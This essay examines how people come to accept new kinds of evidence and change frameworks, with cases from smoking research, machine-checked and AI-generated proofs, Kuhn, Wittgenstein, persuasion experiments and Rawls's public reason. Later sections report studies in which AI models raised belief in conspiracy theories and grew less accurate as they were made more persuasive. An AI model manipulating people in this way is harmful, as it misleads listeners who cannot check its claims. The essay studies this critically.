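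The same argument applies to a gene, and the required difference is larger for heavy smokers. Burney (1959), the US Surgeon General, reported annual lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. The gene would have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. The risk also fell for people who quit, most of all for those who had stopped at least ten years earlier, so the gene would have to influence who quits too. Fisher replied to such findings that any theory explaining the main association would be expected to explain these too. But his twin data showed only that genes have some influence on smoking, which is far less than the calculation requires.

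The calculation didn't rule out such a gene. Identical twins could provide a more direct test, since if one smokes and the other doesn't, their genes can't explain a difference in risk. Later twin studies found more lung cancer in the twin who smoked.

Doll and Hill also argued in 1950 that the association was specific to lung cancer, because they found no link between smoking and other respiratory diseases or cancers elsewhere in the body. Larger studies then linked smoking to many other diseases. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, thought an association with so many diseases was more likely to come from a flaw in the studies than from smoking itself. Cornfield and his colleagues replied that tobacco smoke is a mixture of many substances, and that a single exposure can cause several diseases, as the London fog of 1952 had done.

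In 1965 Hill listed nine things to consider before treating an association as causal. They were its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, whether the supposed cause came first, whether disease increased with exposure, its biological plausibility, its coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence and analogy with known causes. He said none was indispensable and warned against giving specificity too much weight. He thought the final question was whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect.

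By 1964 most experts had accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer. The Public Health Service (1964) said it was reassessing the evidence because much new data had appeared since its previous review in 1959. It let interested organisations, including the Tobacco Institute, reject candidates for the reviewing committee, and it excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

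Several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses had come to support the same conclusion. Studies that began with healthy people and waited for deaths, such as the one Doll and Hill began with British doctors in 1951, couldn't be distorted by sick people's biased memories, and their results matched those of the earlier interviews. Some opponents held out. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960) still emphasised the problem's complexity and the number of suspected factors. He was scientific director of the tobacco industry's research committee, so his resistance is weak evidence that his standards differed from those of other scientists.

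### Proofs by machine

Mathematicians traditionally accept a theorem when they can follow its proof. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain one of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries. The computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map, because a four-colouring of a smaller map could always be extended to the whole map. Nobody could repeat these checks by hand.

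In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it and check each step. The four-colour proof instead relied on a computer having run correctly, and the evidence for that comes from experience with computers. Tymoczko compared this to a community of Martians who come to trust a brilliant mathematician called Simon, and who accept "Simon says" as a reason when his proofs become too long to write down. Computers may be more trustworthy than Simon, but the evidence for that isn't mathematical.

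Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. On this view, the computer gave mathematicians a new way to check. They already accepted some very long arguments that no single person had checked in full, and relied on colleagues for the rest. Tymoczko could say that someone was able to inspect each part of such an argument. But a reader who trusts another mathematician's word is also relying on evidence about reliability, so the difference is smaller than he suggested.

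The doubt became a practical problem when Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. According to the conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Hales's proof combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but couldn't check all the calculations. A journal published it in 2005.

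Hales wasn't satisfied with 99 per cent certainty, and led a project to write out the proof in a formal language so that a small program could check every step against the rules of logic. The team finished in 2014. Georges Gonthier had done the same for the four-colour theorem by 2005. Anyone who still doubts either proof must doubt the checking program, the computer it ran on or the translation of the theorem into the formal language, and can test the first two by using different programs and machines.

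Artificial intelligence has made this kind of checking more urgent by producing proofs faster than people can read them. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Clubic's *Une preuve produite par l'IA est-elle vraiment fiable ?* ("Is a proof produced by AI really reliable?") notes that the mathematicians Tim Gowers and Joseph Myers checked the solutions, but that DeepMind didn't publish its full method for over a year.

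Research problems are harder to use as tests. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level problems (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). The mathematicians who set the problems had already solved them, so they could judge the answers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such cases is hard to establish without expert review.

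In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years, with formal proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean users can mark a missing step with the word "sorry", and Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's proofs contained no such marks. An AI produced the arguments, but people at OpenAI helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

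The next releases were harder to judge. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen showed that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

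Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the statement expresses what they intended. For example, if someone defined "fluid flow" so carelessly that nothing satisfied the definition, Lean would accept a proof that every fluid flow is smooth, and also a proof that none is.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Less than a day later, the company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an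 argument in one and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Mathematicians also disagree about what they need besides correctness. Before the release, OpenAI had approached several of them about an advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, distinguishes results that some mathematician fully understands from results that nobody yet understands. It recommends that the mathematician responsible for a result that is understood submit it to a journal and give talks about it as usual. If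 nobody yet understands the result, it recommends that the AI company formalise the proof as far as possible and state clearly what it hasn't formalised. The company should also publish the prompts, explain how it chose the problems, say how many comparable ones its models failed to solve, and pay for work that helps people understand the results.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The failures make no difference to a proof that Lean has checked, but they matter for an unchecked one, for much the same reason that Mayo cares about a drug trial's unreported searches. If a model produces thousands of arguments and the company picks out the ones that look convincing, some of those will be wrong.

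Formal checking has therefore become an accepted way to establish that a theorem is true, provided that people confirm what the formal statement means. Mathematicians still expect a proof to explain the result. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI rubbish, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Later that month OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept its 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. Other mathematicians can't check the proof until it is published.

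### Whether standards change together or piece by piece

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists in a field normally share a paradigm, an established way of working that includes theories, model solutions and standards. When a new paradigm replaces the old one, the standards usually change too. Many of Newton's contemporaries wanted gravity explained by particles pushing on one another. Newton's theory offered no such explanation, and as it succeeded, scientists came to accept gravity without one. Kuhn thought that each paradigm tends to meet its own standards and fall short of its rival's, so arguments about which is better are partly circular. He later added that scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but may apply and weigh them differently.

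Larry Laudan, in *Science and Values* (1984), agreed that standards change but denied that they have to change all at once. He distinguished scientists' theories, methods and aims, and argued that scientists can use any of these to criticise the others. A factual discovery can show that a method doesn't serve its aim. When doctors found that patients may feel better merely because they expect to, they had reason to stop telling patients in a trial which treatment they were receiving. When they found that a doctor's expectations could also affect the results, they had reason not to tell the doctors either. Their aim of finding out which drugs work stayed the same. Scientists can also criticise an aim if what they know suggests that nobody can achieve it, or if it conflicts with what they actually do.

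Laudan's model fits the smoking dispute well. Fisher, Doll and Hill all wanted to know what caused the disease and used the same statistics. The interviews, the calculation about hidden causes and the studies of healthy people each removed one objection while the rest of the science stayed in place. Specificity at first counted in favour of causation but lost much of its weight when new findings showed that smokers died of many diseases, so the standard changed for a reason that people could state.

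Kuhn's account is a better fit for the debate about counting patients, at least in the 1830s. Louis wanted general knowledge about a treatment, while d'Amador thought medicine was about the individual patient, and each could say the other's evidence missed the point. Even so, Louis found an argument that d'Amador could not easily reject given his own practice, since doctors who rely on experience also compare cases. Random allocation then improved the method without requiring anyone to give up the aim of treating individuals well.

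Tymoczko's view of the four-colour theorem resembles Kuhn's, because he thought that accepting it changed the idea of proof itself. Later developments look more like Laudan's model. Mathematicians learned from computers' failures and successes which parts of a calculation needed checking, and formal proofs met the demand for a check of every step, even though no person could read every step. The older idea of proof had combined certainty with understanding, and mathematicians have had to separate the two because computers can now provide certainty without understanding.

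These cases count against the claim that people can judge a new standard only from within it. They don't show that Laudan is right about science in general, because three cases are a small sample and none involves a change of theory as large as the one from ancient to modern astronomy. Kuhn could also say that we should expect gradual change when the parties share a paradigm, as Fisher and Hill largely did.

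### How new evidence gains acceptance

The most direct way to defend a new method is to test it on questions that both sides can already answer. Doll and Hill checked their interviewers this way, using 209 misdiagnosed patients who everyone agreed did not have lung cancer. Sankey's proposal to test the Azande oracle on the weather uses the same approach, as does testing an AI system on Olympiad problems before giving it open ones.

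Testing a method on questions with known answers can quickly persuade a sceptic. Suppose she accepts the answers used to mark the test, but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the method is right 95 per cent of the time, and that otherwise it is no better than tossing a coin. If it answers ten independent yes-or-no questions correctly, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 613. Her odds that the method works rise from 1:9 to about 68:1, a probability of more than 98 per cent.

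A successful test result applies to new questions only if they resemble the ones tested. AlphaProof's Olympiad solutions are weak evidence for the reliability of an argument hundreds of pages long in a specialised field, where errors are harder to spot. Someone who relies on the test has to argue that the differences between the questions don't matter, and a sceptic may have good reasons to think they do.

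Other arguments worked by showing opponents that they already depended on something similar. Louis pointed to doctors' reliance on memory, and Teller to mathematicians' trust in each other. Davson-Galle recommends this approach, which can be effective even when the parties share little else. But opponents can respond by raising their own standards. A mathematician who learns that nobody has checked a long human proof in full may decide to trust that proof less rather than trust the computer more.

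Turning objections into requirements that someone could meet also helped. The objection that groups differed led to random allocation, the objection that there might be a hidden cause led to an estimate of how common that cause would have to be, and the objection that nobody could check a calculation led to a formal proof. Critics deserve some of the credit for these improved methods, even those who, like Fisher, never accepted the conclusion. An objection that nobody could ever meet doesn't help in this way, and Fisher's would have become one if he had answered every new finding by supposing a gene that produced exactly that finding.

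These methods are less useful when people disagree about aims. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (2026) reports on the Leiden Declaration. Its signatories complain about unreliable proofs, which better checking could fix, but also warn that mathematicians may come to favour questions that suit AI. The Association for Human Mathematics has gone further, asking mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and calling the release of more than 700 files at once a display of power, not scholarship. A Lean proof for every manuscript wouldn't answer that complaint, because the Association could accept that all the theorems are true and still object to how OpenAI produces them.

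## Persuasion and conversion between frameworks

Critics and supporters of medical statistics or computer proofs shared enough standards to argue about the new evidence and test it. In remarks 608 to 612 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein imagines a meeting between people who seem to share no such standard (quoted in full in Hitchcock's *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, 2020). He asks whether it is wrong to be guided by physics, and replies that this is exactly what people call having a good ground. He then supposes that we meet people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. If we call this wrong, he asks, aren't we using our own "language-game", our way of speaking and acting, as a base for attacking theirs? Where two such principles really clash, he expects each side to call the other fools and heretics. He would still give the others reasons, but he wonders how far reasons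 go, and writes that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion", giving the example of missionaries converting natives.

Perissinotto (2015), in *How Long Has the Earth Existed?*, notes that Wittgenstein contrasts persuasion with giving reasons, compares it to conversion, and describes it as giving someone one's own picture of the world. Wittgenstein also imagines a king brought up to believe that the world began with him. Wittgenstein thinks Moore might convert the king but couldn't prove him wrong. The king would come to see the world differently, perhaps because the new view struck him as simpler or more symmetrical.

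### Whether the reasons have run out

Hitchcock thinks that Wittgenstein gave up on reasons too early. Wittgenstein had in mind the question of what temperature water boils at. Hitchcock suggests that someone who would normally ask an oracle could put a thermometer in the water, first asking the oracle to approve the experiment if necessary. He would also ask what has made the person trust the oracle, which questions they think it can answer, and whether they already rely on physics without noticing. He would answer similar questions about his own trust in physics, including some about theories that physicists have abandoned.

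Hitchcock has a personal reason for disliking Fogelin's use of these remarks. He was in the audience in 1983 when Fogelin presented his paper, and at the time he thought abortion was wrong. Fogelin described people who held that view as believing that an immortal soul enters the egg, which seemed to Hitchcock a caricature. He knew the biology and believed in the human rights recognised in international law, as he assumed the rest of the audience did. He resented the suggestion that only something other than reasons could change his mind.

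He now argues that nobody is ever justified in reaching that verdict about an opponent. The argument comes from D. M. Adams, who advises on ethics in health care. Adams describes a young woman with little or no consciousness whose husband and parents disagree about whether to stop feeding her artificially. However long the family argues, they can't know that they have exhausted the considerations that might lead them to agree.

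Adams is right that they can't know this, but people often have to stop looking for something without knowing that it isn't there. The family, for example, may have to decide this week. Hitchcock's experience supports the more limited conclusion that reasons may fail because the person offering them has misunderstood the opponent's view.

### Whether a conversion can be rational

It is hard to see how converting from one framework to another could be rational. Before converting, a person has only the old standards, which don't require the change. The new standards may support it, but the person accepts them only after converting. Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Wee and sceptics about conversion respond to this problem differently.

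*Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012; first published in 1977) starts with everyday shocks. A man who believed his employers valued him is suddenly fired, or people he thought were close friends vote to keep him out of their club. He has to work out what happened and why he misread the signs for so long. Corfield (2006), in *More about MacIntyre*, quotes MacIntyre's view that such a crisis ends when the person constructs a new narrative that explains both how he could reasonably have held his old beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly. MacIntyre thinks the most anyone can claim for the new view is that it is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far".

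MacIntyre's scientific example is Galileo. Late medieval astronomers used calculations that conflicted with their own physics, and some responded by treating the calculations as mere devices for fitting observations. On MacIntyre's reading, Galileo's work showed what earlier astronomers had got right, where they had gone wrong, and why. MacIntyre uses this to argue against Kuhn's view that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. If a later narrative can explain an earlier one's failures, he argues, scientists can make progress across a change of paradigm.

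In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that people in one tradition may face problems that they can't solve by their own standards, and then learn from a rival tradition why they were bound to fail. Their old framework couldn't have produced this explanation, but if they find it convincing by their own standards, those standards give them a reason to admit that the rival is better. Strictly, this isn't a conversion, because the old standards support the change. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) describes such a change in religious traditions as a movement towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational choice.

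This answer requires the old framework to be in trouble by its own standards, which is not the case in another of MacIntyre's examples. As Corfield retells it, someone in Ireland in 1700 lives among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. The Irish call a place Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, and hold that nobody can own its land. The English call it Londonderry and regard it as a settlement whose land belonged to nobody until the settlers made it their property. Each community can say that the other has misunderstood the land, but neither account explains a failure that the other community would admit to.

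A narrative that explains past errors is also easy to find. Someone who joins a cult is usually given an explanation of why she didn't see the truth before. MacIntyre can reply that the explanation has to convince people who still hold the old view, and that Henry's story about evil forces corrupting the laboratories would not convince a geologist. But the geologist may not convince Henry either if she explains his belief by his upbringing. When neither side admits to a failure, they can't use MacIntyre's test to decide who should change.

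Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, responds to the problem by arguing that people can rationally change their views without an argument from accepted standards. On his view, people in a deep disagreement have different versions of a concept that they need to reason at all, such as evidence or fairness. For example, some parents report seeing a child's first signs of autism shortly after a vaccination. A scientist takes such reports seriously but gives more weight to studies of whole populations, while a vaccine sceptic treats the reports as the model of evidence. More statistics won't persuade the sceptic, who will assume that the statistics leave something out.

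Wee thinks that people can resolve such disputes by what he calls extraordinary means. For example, a policymaker who opposes affirmative action because she thinks of fairness as equal opportunity for individuals might change her mind after studying her country's history of oppression at length and talking to its victims. A politician who supports affirmative action might change his mind after people who lost out under it repeatedly question him. In both cases, the person learns from experience that their concept of fairness leaves out needs they had neglected or not known about. Ordinary reasons can prepare for this change but don't usually bring it about. The change is gradual, as in Pritchard's indirect approach to hinges, and nobody can make it at will.

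Wee adds that ordinary disagreements often end in a similar way. Two politicians who both support affirmative action may disagree about how fast to introduce it. The more idealistic one accepts a slower pace after talking to voters, because he now cares more about winning them over, and nobody would call him irrational.

This is a realistic description of how people change their minds about fairness, but the two examples move people in opposite directions. If the policymaker and the politician both had the experiences Wee describes, they would swap positions and still disagree. Each would have learned something real, since both groups of victims exist. But changing your mind after meeting one group doesn't show which concept of fairness is better, and whoever arranged the meetings could choose the result.

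The sceptical response is that changes of framework have only causes, not reasons. Buckhalter (2013), in *Communication and Conversion in Wittgenstein's 'On Certainty'*, comes close to this. He argues that Moore and the king differ over what counts as a good inference, so logical argument can't move the king. Simplicity and symmetry might, but Buckhalter classes them as aesthetic and therefore non-rational. Wittgenstein similarly writes that a language-game's success may be the cause of people playing it, but is not the ground.

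But simplicity isn't always a matter of taste. As in Owen's calculation about the coin, a theory that could fit almost any result gains little support from the one that occurs. The king might reasonably prefer a simple view for this reason, even if he couldn't explain why.

The division between reasons and causes also leaves out whether the process would have changed the person's mind even if the new framework were worse. Hunger or flattery can lead someone to accept a faith whatever its merits, so her conversion is no evidence for it. Years of geological fieldwork are different because they could turn up evidence against the theory. This question doesn't give the two sides a neutral test, since they may disagree about which processes are sensitive to a framework's merits. But it explains how a change of mind can be rational even when something other than an argument caused it.

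### Kuhn and the saying about funerals

Kuhn also wrote about conversion, which he compared to suddenly seeing a drawing of a duck as a rabbit. According to Hitchcock, Kuhn's version differs from Wittgenstein's. Kuhn said only that neither side can *prove* its theory superior, and he thought scientists give each other good reasons throughout. He distinguished persuasion from conversion. A scientist is persuaded when he accepts the rival theory in translation, and converted later, when he starts to think in its terms.

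An author's reputation can also influence scientists. Buckhalter cites Kuhn's story about Lord Rayleigh, a famous physicist whose name was accidentally left off a paper he sent to the British Association. The Association first rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then accepted it with apologies when it learned who had written it. Kuhn thought the first supporters of a new paradigm have to act partly on faith, because the old paradigm has failed on a few problems and the new one has hardly been tried. Their work then produces the arguments that convince others.

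Kuhn quoted the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. People now shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time." Kuhn was less pessimistic than Planck. He thought that some older scientists might resist indefinitely, but that most could be reached in one way or another.

David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's remark in 1978 on 67 British scientists who were Darwin's contemporaries. They compared each scientist's age when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859 with when, if ever, he accepted that species evolve. Older scientists were somewhat slower to accept evolution, but age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation. Peter Messeri later found that some older geologists were quicker than their younger colleagues to accept that continents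 move.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while other researchers published over 8 per cent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to block rivals through journals or grants, so outsiders may have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leader.

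The two results are compatible because Hull and his colleagues measured what individuals believed, while Azoulay and his colleagues measured who published. Hull's team found that most of these individuals could change their minds at any age. Azoulay's team found that a leader's death changes who enters a field and which ideas they bring, but didn't show that the leader had been wrong or that anyone had resisted a better theory. Neither study is a strong test of conversion between paradigms, because many naturalists accepted evolution without accepting natural selection, and most of the fields Azoulay's team studied were too small to have their own paradigm.

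### Experiments on entrenched views

Historical studies can't easily separate the effect of the reasons people heard from the effects of everything else that was happening to them. Experimenters can do this by randomly choosing who has a conversation and then measuring opinions for months afterwards.

In a 2016 study, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested deep canvassing, in which a campaigner listens to a voter without judging them and asks about their own experiences. They had earlier helped expose problems in a widely reported study of the method, which *Science* then retracted. In their experiment, 56 canvassers spoke for about ten minutes each with voters in South Florida about transgender people, while other voters talked about recycling. The canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people face something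 similar. Among the 501 voters who came to the door, those who had this conversation became less prejudiced than those who talked about recycling, and the difference lasted at least three months. They also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after hearing arguments against it.

In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In the first, on immigration, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. Conversations that also included an exchange of personal stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, but only by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the range past about 3 per cent of the others.

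Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found much larger effects from facts in a 2024 study of conspiracy theories. The 2,190 American participants each described a theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then had three rounds of written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model told to change their minds. A control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the fall was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers no longer thought their theory more likely true than false. The average believer still did, since a 20 per cent fall would, for example, take someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 100.

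In a follow-up, Costello and his colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when they stopped the model from using facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on special trust in machines. In 2026, however, Costello and another group reported that GPT-4o could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as effectively as it could lower it among 2,724 participants who started out unsure about the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory, and a second conversation could undo the increase in belief.

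All these results come from people who had agreed to a conversation and reported their own beliefs afterwards, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere. Conversation can also fail, as when two groups of forecasters who disagreed about the risks of AI barely changed their views after weeks of discussion.

In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. But people can change their opinion on a policy or give to a charity without changing the standards they use to judge such things.

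### New beliefs or new frameworks

Most of these changes happened within people's frameworks. The voters in Florida already thought it wrong to treat someone badly for being different, and the canvassers connected that belief to a group the voters had not applied it to. The meat-eater took the same kind of step when he learned about factory farms. The conspiracy believers already thought that facts about steel, flight paths or vaccines mattered; otherwise the model's facts wouldn't have moved them. Many people who seem unreachable may never have met anyone who knew enough about their particular evidence to answer it.

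One sign of a wider change is that participants in the 2024 study also became slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed. They may have begun to doubt a general habit, such as preferring, like Barker's Connie, to explain events as something people intended. But some facts could also have carried over from one theory to another, or participants could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. To tell these apart, researchers could wait for a new event and see how participants explain it. Someone who had changed a standard should explain it differently than they would have before.

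Deep canvassing also shows that the line between giving reasons and other forms of persuasion isn't sharp. A voter's memory of being mocked is a reason to think mockery hurts, but the same facts stated as an argument might not have affected the voter. Deep canvassing resembles what Wee calls extraordinary means, but it takes ten minutes instead of years.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

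Fogelin asked what is wrong with using techniques of persuasion from the start if people will have to fall back on them in the end. Hitchcock admits that Fogelin may not have been recommending this. He answers that giving up on reasons means dismissing the other person's point of view and failing to respect them as a person. He calls this intellectual colonialism, with Wittgenstein's missionaries in mind.

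MacIntyre saw the same danger throughout modern moral debate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, his book *After Virtue* (1981) describes a "culture of emotivism" in which people use moral language to manipulate each other's attitudes and choices. They seem to appeal to objective standards, but those standards hide arbitrary preferences. If he is right, some apparent arguments about abortion or quotas are attempts to persuade without shared reasons.

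Such persuasion isn't always manipulation. Taking a friend to hear music he says he dislikes appeals to no reason he accepts, but it doesn't trick him. The philosopher Robert Noggle suggested in 1996 that a manipulator tries to lead someone into beliefs, desires or feelings that the manipulator himself regards as faulty. A canvasser who invents a sad story is manipulating the voter, because she wants him to believe something she knows is false, but if the story is true, she may only be showing him something he had overlooked.

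Noggle's test is too easy on sincere people. A missionary who offers food only to converts may believe that he is saving them, but he still takes unfair advantage of their hunger. It also helps to ask whether the method would still work if the other person understood how it worked, and whether the persuader would accept a rival using it. The missionary would presumably object if a rival faith won his converts back by offering more food. The history lessons and meetings that might change the policymaker's mind do better on these questions, as long as whoever arranges them doesn't hide the people who lost out.

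AI systems make these questions harder because they can persuade so many people at once. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Someone talking to such a model hears only what sound like reasons, many of them good by the listener's own standards, and cannot practically check them all during the conversation. The listener may therefore be manipulated even though both sides appear to agree completely about what counts as evidence.

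## Public reason and lasting disagreement

School boards and parliaments usually have to decide before everyone agrees. Many political philosophers therefore ask how people who will keep disagreeing can live under the same laws on fair terms. John Rawls gave the best-known answer in *Political Liberalism* (2005; first published in 1993).

### Rawls's fair terms

Rawls starts from what he calls the fact of *reasonable pluralism*. People who are free to think, speak and worship as they like come to hold different religious, moral and philosophical outlooks, which he calls comprehensive doctrines, and many of these are reasonable. He thinks a government could make everyone share one only by oppression, so he treats this pluralism as permanent.

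He explains it by the *burdens of judgment*, the reasons why careful and honest people reach different conclusions. Suppose two citizens are deciding whether the law should let doctors help dying patients end their lives. The evidence from countries with such laws is complex and conflicting. Both citizens care about patients' freedom and about protecting frail people from pressure, but they weigh these differently. "Unbearable suffering" is a vague phrase, so they have to use their judgement in borderline cases. One is a hospice nurse and the other watched his father die in pain, and such experiences affect how people assess evidence and values. Different kinds of moral considerations also support each side, and any law will sacrifice something of value. The two can therefore disagree without either being selfish or illogical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* calls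 this the most influential account of such pluralism, though it has many critics.

Rawls thinks that people who disagree in this way can still share a political conception of justice, which covers basic rights, opportunities and the means to use them. If followers of all the main doctrines in a society support this conception for their own reasons, the society has an *overlapping consensus*. A Quaker may support religious freedom because he thinks faith has to be sincere, and an atheist because he thinks nobody should have to pretend to believe. Rawls contrasts this with a truce, such as the one between Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe, in which each side tolerated the other only because it couldn't win. A truce may end when one side grows stronger, but people who support religious freedom on principle have no reason to abandon it when their own side gains power.

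*Public reason* requires officials to justify laws and policies by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) applies it to judges, legislators, ministers and candidates when they deal with the constitution or basic justice. Churches, universities and newspapers are exempt. Ordinary citizens follow it by voting as though they were legislators. The duty is moral, since a legal duty would violate freedom of speech. Officials may give religious reasons, provided that they offer suitable political reasons in due course. Arguments from atheism face the same limits, because Rawls counts a secular philosophy as a comprehensive doctrine too.

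A reason must meet the *criterion of reciprocity*, which requires people who propose terms to think it at least reasonable for others to accept them as free and equal citizens, without manipulation or pressure. Rawls remarks that the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake. But Calvin couldn't reasonably have expected Servetus to accept the reason. When officials and voters meet this criterion, a law that the majority supports also binds those who think another law would be better.

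Officials need facts as well as principles. Rawls lets them use common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (quoted in Badano and Bonotti 2020, *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*). It is unclear who has to find the science uncontroversial. If only scientists' opinions matter, the condition assumes an authority that some citizens reject. If every citizen's opinion matters, officials can't rely on radioactive dating in a country with many creationists. *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (Jønch-Clausen and Kappel 2016) examines several ways of justifying science's special status within Rawls's theory and concludes that none works.

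### Creationism in American schools

In 1968 the US Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas ban on teaching evolution, and in 1987 a Louisiana law that required schools to teach "creation science" alongside evolution. Creationists had defended equal treatment as fair. *Statslig neutralitet* ("State neutrality"), a Danish paper, quotes one of them, Morris, calling it the only approach consistent with religious freedom, civil rights and scientific objectivity. The paper asks why a state that should be neutral between its citizens' values should not also be neutral between their views of the facts.

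In October 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, voted 6–3 to make pupils aware of problems in Darwin's theory and of alternatives, including intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer. The district told biology teachers to read out a short statement saying that evolution was "not a fact" and that pupils could consult a book on intelligent design. Eleven parents sued, and Judge John E. Jones III ruled in their favour in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005).

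The US Constitution forbids the government to establish a religion. Jones found that the board's real purpose was to promote one. The board had consulted no scientists, and most of the members who voted for the policy admitted that they didn't know exactly what intelligent design was. He also ruled that intelligent design is not science, because its supporters appeal to supernatural causes, they treat any gap in the theory of evolution as evidence of design, and scientists have refuted their criticisms of evolution. He took no position on whether intelligent design is true.

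This restraint fits Rawls's idea that public reason should not attack anyone's religion. But Jones still had to choose between standards. He relied on "ground rules" that limit scientists to testable natural explanations, and the board's expert witnesses wanted to change those rules. One of them, the biochemist Michael Behe, admitted that his broader definition of science would also include astrology. Jones did have some common ground, because experts on both sides recognised the National Academy of Sciences as the country's most prestigious scientific association, and it had said that intelligent design is not science.

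Laudan had criticised a similar ruling from Arkansas in 1982. He argued that creationists do make testable claims, such as those about the age of the Earth, and that the real objection is that these claims have failed the tests. This seems the better argument for keeping young-earth creationism out of science lessons. But it would have required a judge to say that some citizens' religious beliefs are false, which Jones avoided.

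Education Week (2005) reported that the ruling had legal force only in the Middle District of Pennsylvania. Voters had already replaced the board members who supported the policy, and the new board didn't appeal. In 2022 the Supreme Court said that it had abandoned the two legal tests Jones used, so another court would need different legal reasoning to reach his conclusion.

### Policies that depend on disputed facts

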